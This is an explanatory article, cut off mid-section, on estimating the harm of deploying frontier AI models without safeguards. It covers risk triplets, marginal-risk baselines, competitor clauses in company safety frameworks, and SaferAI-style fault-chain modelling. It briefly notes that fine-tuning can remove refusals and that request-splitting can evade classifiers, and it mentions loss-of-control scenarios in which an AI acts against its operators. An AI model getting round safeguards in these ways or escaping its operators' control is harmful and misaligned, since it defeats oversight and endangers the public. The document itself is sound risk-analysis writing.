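# Estimating the consequences of deploying frontier AI systems without safeguards

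## What is an estimate of harm "without safeguards"?

An estimate of harm "without safeguards" is an attempt to work out what would probably happen if a company let people use an AI system without its protections. The estimate is conditional, so an analyst can put a figure on the damage without thinking that anyone will release the system that way. Similarly, an engineer can calculate how far the water would reach if a dam broke without predicting that it will break.

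Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, together with the software around them. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, covers this kind of AI. Its range of uses is a large part of why harm is difficult to estimate. The designers of a nuclear power station can go through the ways it might fail at its one job, but the developer of a model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about viruses cannot list all its uses in advance.

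### Deployment and safeguards

Deploying a model means putting it to use, which a company can do in several ways. It can offer the model to the public through an app or an API (an interface through which other people's software sends the model requests). It can restrict the model to selected customers, or widen access in stages and watch what people do at each one. It can use the model only inside the company, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also treats as deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the transparency of internal deployment decisions among the field's unsettled questions. Or the company can publish the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Publishing the weights is hard to undo because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026)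 puts it, an open-weight release creates permanent and widely distributed access. A company that hosts a model can still close an account or tighten a filter after release.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sorts developers' safeguards into five families:

- Limits on what the model knows. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to erase particular knowledge afterwards ("unlearning").
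- Trained behaviour, above all the refusal of harmful requests.
- Detection. Separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers, and the company blocks the answer, ends the session or passes the case to a human reviewer.
- Access control, which covers identity checks on users and also restrictions on the model itself, such as running it in a closed environment with little or no network access.
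- Help for other people's defences, for instance support for the screening of DNA orders or for tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The Forum itself acknowledges that none of these safeguards is fully reliable. A small amount of further training can restore "unlearned" knowledge, and training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's refusals. Users can get past some classifiers by splitting a malicious request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. So even a system deployed "with safeguards" is protected only to a degree.

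Other papers group safeguards differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises the International AI Safety Report's scheme as four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* moves from data to model to system to the wider ecosystem, and leaves security out of its scope. Security of the weights should be on the list here, because a thief who copies the weights bypasses every filter on the company's servers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found commitments to protect the weights in eleven of twelve company policies.

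### Risk as three questions

Most work on AI risk borrows its idea of risk from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did happen. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

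*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" distinguishes risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries little risk because the ship is a safeguard. The paper writes this as "risk = hazard / safeguards" to show that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. The formula is illustrative, since taken literally it would make the risk of any system without safeguards infinite.

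For AI, the hazard is something the model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities are sources of risk, and that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output. A test may show that a model can explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, but not how many people would ask, how many of those would succeed, or how other people would be affected.

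An invented example shows how safeguards enter. Suppose that misuse of some model could lead to two events in the coming year. One is a fraud campaign that costs $200 million, with a probability of 10% if the model has no safeguards. The other is the failure of a payment network, at a cost of $5 billion and with a probability of 1%. Expected harm is each loss multiplied by its probability, summed:

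0.10 × $200 million + 0.01 × $5,000 million = $70 million

This is the pre-mitigation risk. Now the company adds refusals and filters. They stop most fraudsters, whose chance of success falls to 2%, but the people able to bring down a payment network mostly find a way round, and their chance falls only to 0.8%. The sum becomes $4 million plus $40 million. That $44 million is the residual risk, and the safeguards have removed $26 million of expected harm. (Neither figure is the model's marginal risk, since some of the fraud might have happened with no model at all.)

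Kaplan and Garrick would have looked beyond the totals. They thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to define it as probability *and* consequence. The example supports their view, because the total fell by more than a third while the payment failure, much the worse of the two events, remained almost as likely as before.

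### What the word "without" removes

Both totals depend on which safeguards the analyst has switched off, and people use the phrase "without safeguards" in at least three ways.

The narrowest definition of "without safeguards" removes only the model's refusals and filters. The company still decides who gets an account, monitors for abuse and protects the weights. Laboratory tests often come close to this condition. METR cites OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research system without these protections were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This finding describes what the model could do for someone who already had access to it.

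A broader meaning of "without safeguards" removes everything the company does, including access checks, monitoring and security of the weights. The theft or publication of a model's weights would produce a similar situation, except that the downloaded model would keep its refusals until somebody trained them away, and would still lack whatever the developer kept out of the training data.

Under the broadest meaning, society's protections are absent too. Police no longer investigate crimes, software firms no longer patch flaws in their products, and companies that make DNA to order no longer check what their customers are buying. This is a far-fetched description of a possible release, since no AI company could bring it about by releasing a model. It is still somewhat useful as a limiting case, because comparing it with the broader meaning shows how much of a model's safety depends on other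 people's work.

The choice of which protections to leave out can affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. The $5 billion loss in the example presumably depends on engineers restoring the payment network within days. If nobody restored it, the loss might be several times larger, even with the same model. Two analysts could therefore agree about a model's abilities but publish very different figures because they made different unstated assumptions about repairs. Anyone who offers such an estimate has to say which protections it leaves out and how well the remaining ones work.

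An estimate can also include a safeguard by accident. Google DeepMind, in METR's excerpts, defines its danger levels by what models might do "absent mitigation measures". Microsoft's framework places a model in its low category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if the model either does not answer questions about such attacks or answers with information that is already public. Under that definition, a model could be rated low because it refuses to answer, and refusal is a safeguard. The definition alone would not catch this problem, but METR lists Microsoft among the companies that intend to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, which should.

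"Business as usual" is a different condition from all of these. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This scenario assumes that organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures specific to AI. The protections of 2025, including model refusals, filters and policing, therefore remain in place, and the panel's figures describe residual risk rather than the danger of AI without safeguards. The figures also cover AI as a whole,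 whereas an estimate for a release covers one model. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise belief, and that small changes in how they defined the severity levels could move some risks across the 10% line.

### A rule for chemical plants

Other industries have had to decide which safeguards to assume still work in a worst case, and the US rule for chemical plants is unusually explicit. In the *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (eCFR, 1994), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances to analyse a worst-case release. Under section 68.25, the operator starts from the largest amount held in a single vessel or pipe. If the substance is a toxic gas, the operator assumes that all of it escapes within ten minutes, normally into a light wind and very stable air. The operator then calculates how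 far a harmful concentration would travel and estimates how many people live within that distance.

Paragraph (h) still lets the operator count passive mitigation in the worst case, meaning equipment that functions without human, mechanical or other energy input, if it would withstand the event that caused the release and still work. The EPA's *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?* gives building enclosures, dikes and containment walls as examples, and excludes sprinklers, water curtains, valves, scrubbers and flares. The operator may also rely on written procedures that cap the quantity in the tank. Active equipment counts only in a separate analysis of "alternative" scenarios, which must be more likely than the worst case. In the EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios*, the manager of a wastewater plant asks about a chlorine scrubber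 designed to stop any release from reaching the neighbours at a harmful concentration. The agency answers that the scrubber may count in the alternative scenario if it would survive the triggering event, but not in the worst case.

So even a regulator's worst case removes only the safeguards that might not be working on the day. Under the same test, if the event is the theft of a model's weights, filters and monitoring do not count, because they run on the company's machines and cannot affect a copy held elsewhere. Refusals are more like a dike, since they travel with the weights and need no staff, but a thief can train them away, and the test does not count a barrier that does not survive the event. Filtered training data has a stronger case for being counted, although a determined user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or by further training. The comparison with chemical accidents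 is also weaker here, because people who misuse AI deliberately look for gaps in its safeguards.

AI analysts could copy another of the rule's requirements unchanged. Section 68.39 requires the operator to keep a record of every control assumed in the worst case and its expected effect on the amount and rate of the release.

### Why anyone wants the estimate

Much of the demand for these estimates comes from AI companies' own safety frameworks, which began to appear in late 2023. METR counted twelve by December 2025, nine of which use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defines these as abilities that could enable extreme harm "if the model is deployed without additional safeguards". One example, from the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic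 technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them.

If tests show that a model has the ability described by a threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) bases that judgement on the risk assessment, the test results and the safeguards already in place. Companies have a practical reason to assess the risk without safeguards first. A model that looks harmless with safeguards on may be harmless without them too, or it may be dangerous but well guarded, and the company can safely relax the safeguards only if the model is harmless without them. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach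 its High level, and even during development for models that reach its Critical level, whatever the plans for deployment.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define tiers of risk by what a model can do.

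A capability threshold falls well short of an estimate of harm. The Forum acknowledges that a model can have the capabilities without harm following. Whoever sets the threshold has to make assumptions about how many people would try to misuse the model and how much damage they would do, and these assumptions are implicit in most of the definitions that METR collected. Touzet and colleagues want developers to state them explicitly, so that regulators can compare the results with risk limits set in advance. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold already makes some of this explicit. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", measured against a baseline without generative AI.

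## Compared with what?

Some of the harm that follows a model's release would have happened without it. To find out how much the release itself adds, an analyst needs two figures, the harm *H* expected if the company releases the model and the harm expected if it does not:

marginal risk = *H*(release) − *H*(no release)

The second figure is the baseline. Economists make the same subtraction when they assess a job-training scheme, as do medical researchers when they assess a drug. The general method is called counterfactual impact assessment because one of the two outcomes is always counterfactual, meaning that it never happens. In a drug trial, some patients don't receive the drug, and their results stand in for the missing outcome. There is only one world to release a model into, so the analyst has to estimate the missing outcome from past data, experiments and judgement.

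Estimates of harm "without safeguards" are also hard to verify. They compare the harm expected from releasing a model unprotected with the harm expected from holding it back. Companies normally release a protected version instead, so no later count of actual harm can directly confirm the difference.

### The candidate baselines

"No release" is also ambiguous. It could mean a world with no AI, or a world without this model but with many similar ones.

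Some analysts compare the release with a world before modern AI. In METR's excerpts, OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons requires meaningful help to novices compared with the "tools available in 2021". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set their baseline at "negligible or no use of AI" and estimate every increase from there. This kind of baseline is fixed, so people can compare results obtained years apart, and there are records of crime and accidents from the period. However, it no longer matches the world, because someone planning an attack today can use chatbots whatever any single company decides. The date is also unsettled. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023 technology as its example of a "pre-AI" world.

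A more realistic baseline includes the tools and models that people already have. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes two companies that seem to use such a baseline. Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, and Microsoft takes into account the open-weight models already available. A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one.

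Another baseline is the same model with its safeguards on. The difference between the two versions is the value of the safeguards, like the $26 million in the payment-network example. Calculating it requires testing both versions, but *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reports that companies and outside evaluators often test one but rarely both. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) ask developers to estimate the "safety gap" between the intact model and one with its safeguards removed before training begins, and cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger.

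Finally, the analyst can assume that if this company holds back, a competitor or an open-weight developer will soon offer the same ability. This baseline relies on a forecast of other people's decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that nobody has settled whether a baseline should include the company's own earlier systems or only its competitors' systems, and whether it should count systems that competitors are expected to release but haven't yet.

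### One release, five answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A company is considering whether to release a model without safeguards. The model is very good at running investment scams, and the company's analysts expect victims to lose $500 million to such scams in the year after the release. They then estimate the losses in the same year under five baselines.

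| Baseline | Losses in the baseline | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | $200 million | $300 million |
| Existing tools and older models | $380 million | $120 million |
| The same model with safeguards | $420 million | $80 million |
| An equivalent open-weight model arrives after four months | $460 million | $40 million |
| An equivalent unprotected model is already available | $500 million | $0 |

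The $460 million is four months at the existing rate of loss plus eight months at the higher rate: (4/12 × $380 million) + (8/12 × $500 million).

In every row, victims lose $500 million if the company goes ahead with the release. The company could still announce any of the five marginal figures without an arithmetic error. Percentages would add to the confusion, because the release increases losses by 150% compared with a world without generative AI, but by 32% compared with a world with existing tools. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the increase in absolute terms for this reason. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

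The zero in the last row is the least reliable number in the table. According to Williams and colleagues, a second dangerous model would add nothing to the risk of misuse only if criminals knew about the first model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a scammer who already has an account with the better-known company may never have heard of the rival's model, or may lack the hardware to run it. The zero makes even less sense for accidents, because if one chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second equally bad chatbot reaches more patients.

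### How long until someone else offers it?

The four-month row in the table is an instance of a simple rule. If harm runs at a steady monthly rate, and an equivalent model would have appeared anyway after *L* months, then

marginal risk = (monthly harm with the release − monthly harm before it) × *L*

After *L* months the two worlds are the same and the difference stops growing. In the example, the release adds $10 million a month, so a lag of four months makes a total difference of $40 million.

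*Beyond the Binary* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag behind closed models at about 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. In the invented example, this would mean $50 million to $220 million. The second key update of the International AI Safety Report, published in November 2025, gave a lag of less than a year, which would keep the figure under $120 million. Neither estimate is safe to apply to a model released in late 2026 without rechecking it. Epoch's wide range also suggests that an average over many tasks may be wrong for the one task that matters.

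The rule uses the lag that would occur if the company did *not* release its model. Published lags were measured when open-weight developers could study and imitate the closed models they were trying to match. If a release helps its imitators, they would have taken longer without it, so an analyst who uses the observed lag will underestimate the marginal risk.

Whether an available model is "equivalent" also depends on who is using it. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A novice may therefore get little from such a model at release. But a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The lag for novices lasts until somebody does this, and it also depends on developers'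 choices. Z.AI, for example, first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A short lag also does not guarantee a small harm. Scam losses accumulate month by month, so a shorter lag reduces the total. But a pandemic that begins during the lag would not end when a rival publishes a similar model. Even where harm is gradual, the extra months may give defenders time to prepare. The formula leaves out this benefit of waiting because it treats the later harm as identical in both worlds.

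### The case for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for marginal risk in the middle of a dispute over whether developers should publish their models' weights. They thought that the two sides were talking past each other. One study had found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information was on the internet, so the finding did not establish that the models had made anyone more dangerous. Their framework has six steps:

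1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot by itself show that the marginal risk has gone up.

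Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases and got different results. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could now adapt an open model to a specific victim and share it with users who had no skill, and many of these models ran on a laptop or phone. The second case shows that the method can find considerable risk, which its critics might doubt. The cybersecurity judgment dates from early 2024 and should not be treated as current. It was conditional on defenders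 keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved.

They also allowed for hypothetical baselines. An analyst can compare publishing the weights with offering the model through an API, but must then ask how well the API's safeguards work. Assuming that the API is safe would wrongly attribute all the harm to publishing the weights.

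Another reason to estimate marginal risk is that it is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, which Williams and colleagues accept even though they criticise one use of it. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their probability. But an experimenter can give one group a model and another group a search engine and see which does better.

Kapoor and colleagues did not present the framework as a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of.

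### A baseline that rises with every release

The main objection to marginal risk concerns what happens when companies use it repeatedly. Suppose that every developer considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than $40 million a year to the scam losses already expected. Starting from the $200 million of the world without generative AI, eight releases could pass this test one after another, and yearly losses would then be $520 million. If *R*₀ is the original level of risk and *R*ₙ the level after *n* releases, the steps add up to the whole increase:

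(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₀

A developer whose baseline moves with the market looks only at the last bracket on the left, while one who keeps the pre-AI baseline looks at the right-hand side. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that, with a moving baseline, each model may appear "incrementally safe" while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Its review of company policies found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. Tse and colleagues give a similar warning about successive open-weight releases.

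Defenders of marginal risk can point to a principle in European transport regulation that is only partly similar. The principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions it as a similar approach. But a new signalling system normally replaces an old one, so the rule keeps total risk from rising, while a new AI model usually joins the models already in use. GAMAB also permits no increase in risk, while the developers' tests allow a small one each time.

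A LessWrong forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* makes the objection on moral grounds. It describes a hypothetical laboratory that does gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Few people would think better of this laboratory if they learned that others were just as careless.

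The comments under the post contain a more technical disagreement. One commenter suggests that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be just three to ten times smaller than the total. This is roughly right when the probabilities are low. If *n* developers each have an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the amount that one developer adds is

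*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With three developers and a probability of 1% each, the total is about 3% and each adds about 1%. The thread also includes a case with three developers at 80% each. The same formula gives a total of 99.2%, of which the third developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, or about a thirtieth. One developer's marginal risk is therefore smallest when the others have already made disaster almost certain, so a rule that permits small additions would be most permissive when everyone ought to stop.

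The best reply is that a company controls only the risk it adds. If it withholds a model and every would-be criminal uses a rival's instead, it has protected nobody. Another comment on the post argues that developers justify their work by their belief that taking part improves the odds of a good outcome, not by how small their marginal risk is. The post's author answered that the criticism was aimed at how institutions use the concept of marginal risk, not at anyone's personal reasons.

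The reply is sound for one company's decision, but it doesn't address the total risk. Someone else would have to monitor that, and Williams and colleagues think a slow build-up of risk is especially plausible if no regulator or similar body does. Reporting the marginal risk against both a fixed and a moving baseline would partly remedy this, and it would take little extra work because both calculations use the same estimate of expected harm after the release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers at least name their baseline and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

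### What companies have written about competitors

By October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. (Their thirteen include Shanghai AI Lab, which METR's twelve do not.)

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The section allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promised to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information supporting that claim.

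Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with the government. The October 2024 version was much broader, and the wording remained in version 2.2 in May 2025. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A competitor's position can thus affect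 whether Anthropic pauses development, as well as how strongly it protects a model.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind argued in its framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. That could be a reason to relax them, or for a government to make them compulsory.

A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, since the scenario could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Removing the exposure at any one mine would not have prevented the disease, yet courts in some countries would hold all five mines liable.

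To invoke one of these clauses honestly, a company must measure a rival's capabilities from outside. Measuring its own is already hard. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 while still unsure whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. The company must also judge the rival's safeguards, some of which are confidential or invisible in the model's answers. Commercial pressure pushes both judgements towards finding that the rival is dangerous and badly protected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse possibility, in which each company acts recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is a sensible limit on this, but a company can keep that promise while standards fall across the whole field.

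### Risks with no earlier version

This comparison assumes that some risk existed before AI. That is true of fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. The pre-AI baseline for loss of control is zero by definition, so the marginal risk equals the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, but not for new ones such as "rogue AI". Kapoor and colleagues left takeover scenarios out of their framework. OpenAI's thresholds, as METR quotes them, similarly distinguish High capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, from Critical ones, which present a new route "with no ready precedent".

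An analyst could still compare a new system with the AI systems already running. For loss of control, though, a competitor's equally risky model is a weak justification for deployment, because the risk does not depend on a criminal choosing one tool over another. Williams and colleagues note that if one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double it, and several escaped models might exchange code or amplify one another's behaviour. In that case, even the formula for independent developers would underestimate the risk.

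## How is a chain built from a model's abilities to actual harm?

A test may find that a model writes convincing fraudulent emails. To estimate the financial losses that could result, an analyst needs a risk scenario, a specified sequence of events that leads from a source of danger to a harm. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario names the source of danger and the conditions that must hold, puts the events in causal order, marks the points where a safeguard might stop them, and ends in a definite harm.

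### Backwards from the harm, forwards from the release

Engineers build such sequences in two directions. A fault tree starts with the harm at the top. The analyst asks what would have to happen just before it, then asks the same about each answer until someone can estimate how likely each remaining event is. The analyst joins events with AND if all of them must happen and with OR if any one of them is enough.

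In one example from Touzet and colleagues, the event at the top of the tree is an election destabilised by AI-generated disinformation. Suppose that this requires convincing fakes, a failure by human reviewers to spot them, and either targeted delivery to voters or amplification by a platform's recommendation algorithm. The tree then has two "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Both include the reviewers' failure, so better reviewing would block both, while a ban on targeted delivery would block only one.

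An event tree starts from a first event and branches forwards. Touzet and colleagues begin one with the public release of a model that lacks sufficient safeguards and can create sophisticated phishing schemes (messages that trick people into revealing information such as passwords). The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method if they do, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure if it goes undetected. The endings range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid. The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities along its branch.

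A fault tree is better for finding the causes of one harm, and an event tree for finding the harms that could follow one release. Analysts can join them in a "bow-tie" diagram, with causes on the left, a critical event such as a break-in at a hospital's network in the middle, and consequences on the right. They also draw the barriers on each side, so a model's refusals would appear on the left and the hospital's backups on the right. Analysts can then conveniently record what an estimate "without safeguards" leaves out by crossing out barriers one at a time.

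### Choosing which chains to build

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI developed their method on cyberattacks. They sort possible attacks by actor, target and method. The actors come from a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure, and the methods from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks. Together these make 560 combinations. Building a risk model for one combination takes a panel of experts up to a month of part-time work, so the whole set could occupy one panel for more than 46 years.

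SaferAI removes implausible pairings of attacker and target, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favours attacks that have been common in the past. It then checks that the remaining scenarios cover the ways AI might help attackers, whether by making them more skilled, letting them attack more often, or making new kinds of attack possible. Its study of cyberattacks uses nine scenarios.

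Because the scenarios are a selection, their risks do not add up to the total risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some breadth for depth. Estimating the total would also require estimating how large a class of attacks each scenario represents.

### SaferAI's six steps

Choosing the scenarios is the first of SaferAI's six steps. In the second, the analysts break each scenario into four factors:

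expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The formula separates actors from attempts because a model might draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster.

The analysts then divide the probability of success into the stages of an attack. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but the estimates can miss some of the ways an attack could succeed. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers could get into a network draws on everything they know about such break-ins. If the question lists only three techniques, the estimate leaves out any others. Two experts may also imagine different attacks, and combining their numbers may then produce an estimate that doesn't match any real attack.

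Long chains can also make the estimated probability of harm too low, because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together. Five stages at 90% each multiply to 59%, and ten multiply to 35%. If experts are reluctant to give any stage more than 90%, an analyst can lower the total just by adding stages. SaferAI's rules help somewhat, since they exclude stages that attackers could skip and stages that would fail for a reason already counted.

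The third step is to estimate every factor for a world with little or no use of AI, mainly from historical rates, case studies and incident reports. To test whether expert reviewers would notice errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and deliberate falsehoods may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

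The fourth step is to choose measurements of the AI model to stand in for missing evidence about real attacks. SaferAI uses benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because trials with human participants are expensive and incident reports are scarce. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the stage in question and that the best models have not yet mastered.

In the fifth step, experts turn benchmark scores into probabilities. The analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, they ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete the stage being assessed. Their answers form a curve, which the analysts can use to convert a new model's score into a probability without consulting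 the experts again. The curve stops at the hardest task, so once models master the benchmark, the analysts need a harder one and another round of questions.

"Full access" presumably means that refusals and account checks do not hinder the attackers, so the result is close to a pre-mitigation estimate. The experts still factor in the victims' defences.

The sixth step combines all these numbers into an estimate of harm, using the rules below.

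### A five-stage chain with numbers

Suppose that 200 criminal groups each attack 50 medium-sized companies a year, hoping to lock their computer systems and demand a ransom. An attack must get through five stages to succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim $2 million. The table gives invented probabilities that an attack gets through each stage, given that it got through the earlier ones. Model A helps with only one stage, and Model B helps a little with all five.

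| Stage | No AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a foothold in the network | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Reach the important systems | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Avoid detection until ready | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Lock the systems | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| The company cannot restore them from backups | 25% | 25% | 31.25% |
| **Whole chain** | **1%** | **2%** | **3.05%** |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$200 million** | **$400 million** | **$610 million** |

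The attackers need all five stages, so the AND rule applies and the probabilities multiply:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Without AI this gives 1%. Ten thousand attempts then produce 100 successes and a loss of $200 million.

The 20% for the foothold comes from the OR rule. Attackers can trick an employee, which works 12% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the company's software, which works 9% of the time. They can try both, and only one has to work, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from one:

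1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.20

SaferAI also has a CHOICE rule for cases where trying one route rules out the others, for instance because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. Attackers who could try only one of these two routes, and always picked the better one, would get in 12% of the time.

Model A doubles the probability of the hardest stage, so the loss doubles. A model that helped only with locking the systems could raise the loss by at most a quarter, because that stage already succeeds 80% of the time. In general, raising a stage's probability from *p* to 100% multiplies the loss by 1/*p*. For this reason, SaferAI saves its experts some work in its cyber models by not asking them how much AI would help with stages that already succeed more than 85% of the time.

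Model B raises each of the five probabilities by only a quarter, and none of these increases would look alarming in a test report. Together they multiply the loss by 1.25⁵, or about 3.05. If Model B also attracted a quarter more groups, and each group attacked a quarter more often and did a quarter more damage per success, the loss would be 1.25⁸ times the original, or about $1.2 billion. A company that tests one dangerous ability at a time could miss the danger of Model B entirely, which is a strong argument for estimating whole chains.

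The example also leaves out the cost of attacks that the company recovers from. Without AI, about 400 attacks a year get as far as locking the systems, and in 300 of those cases the company restores them from backups. The formula counts these 300 attacks as failures, but at $100,000 each, they would add $30 million a year in losses. An event tree would have included them as a separate outcome.

### When the stages share a cause

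The percentages in the table apply to attackers who have completed the earlier stages. An analyst who forgets this condition can get a very different answer.

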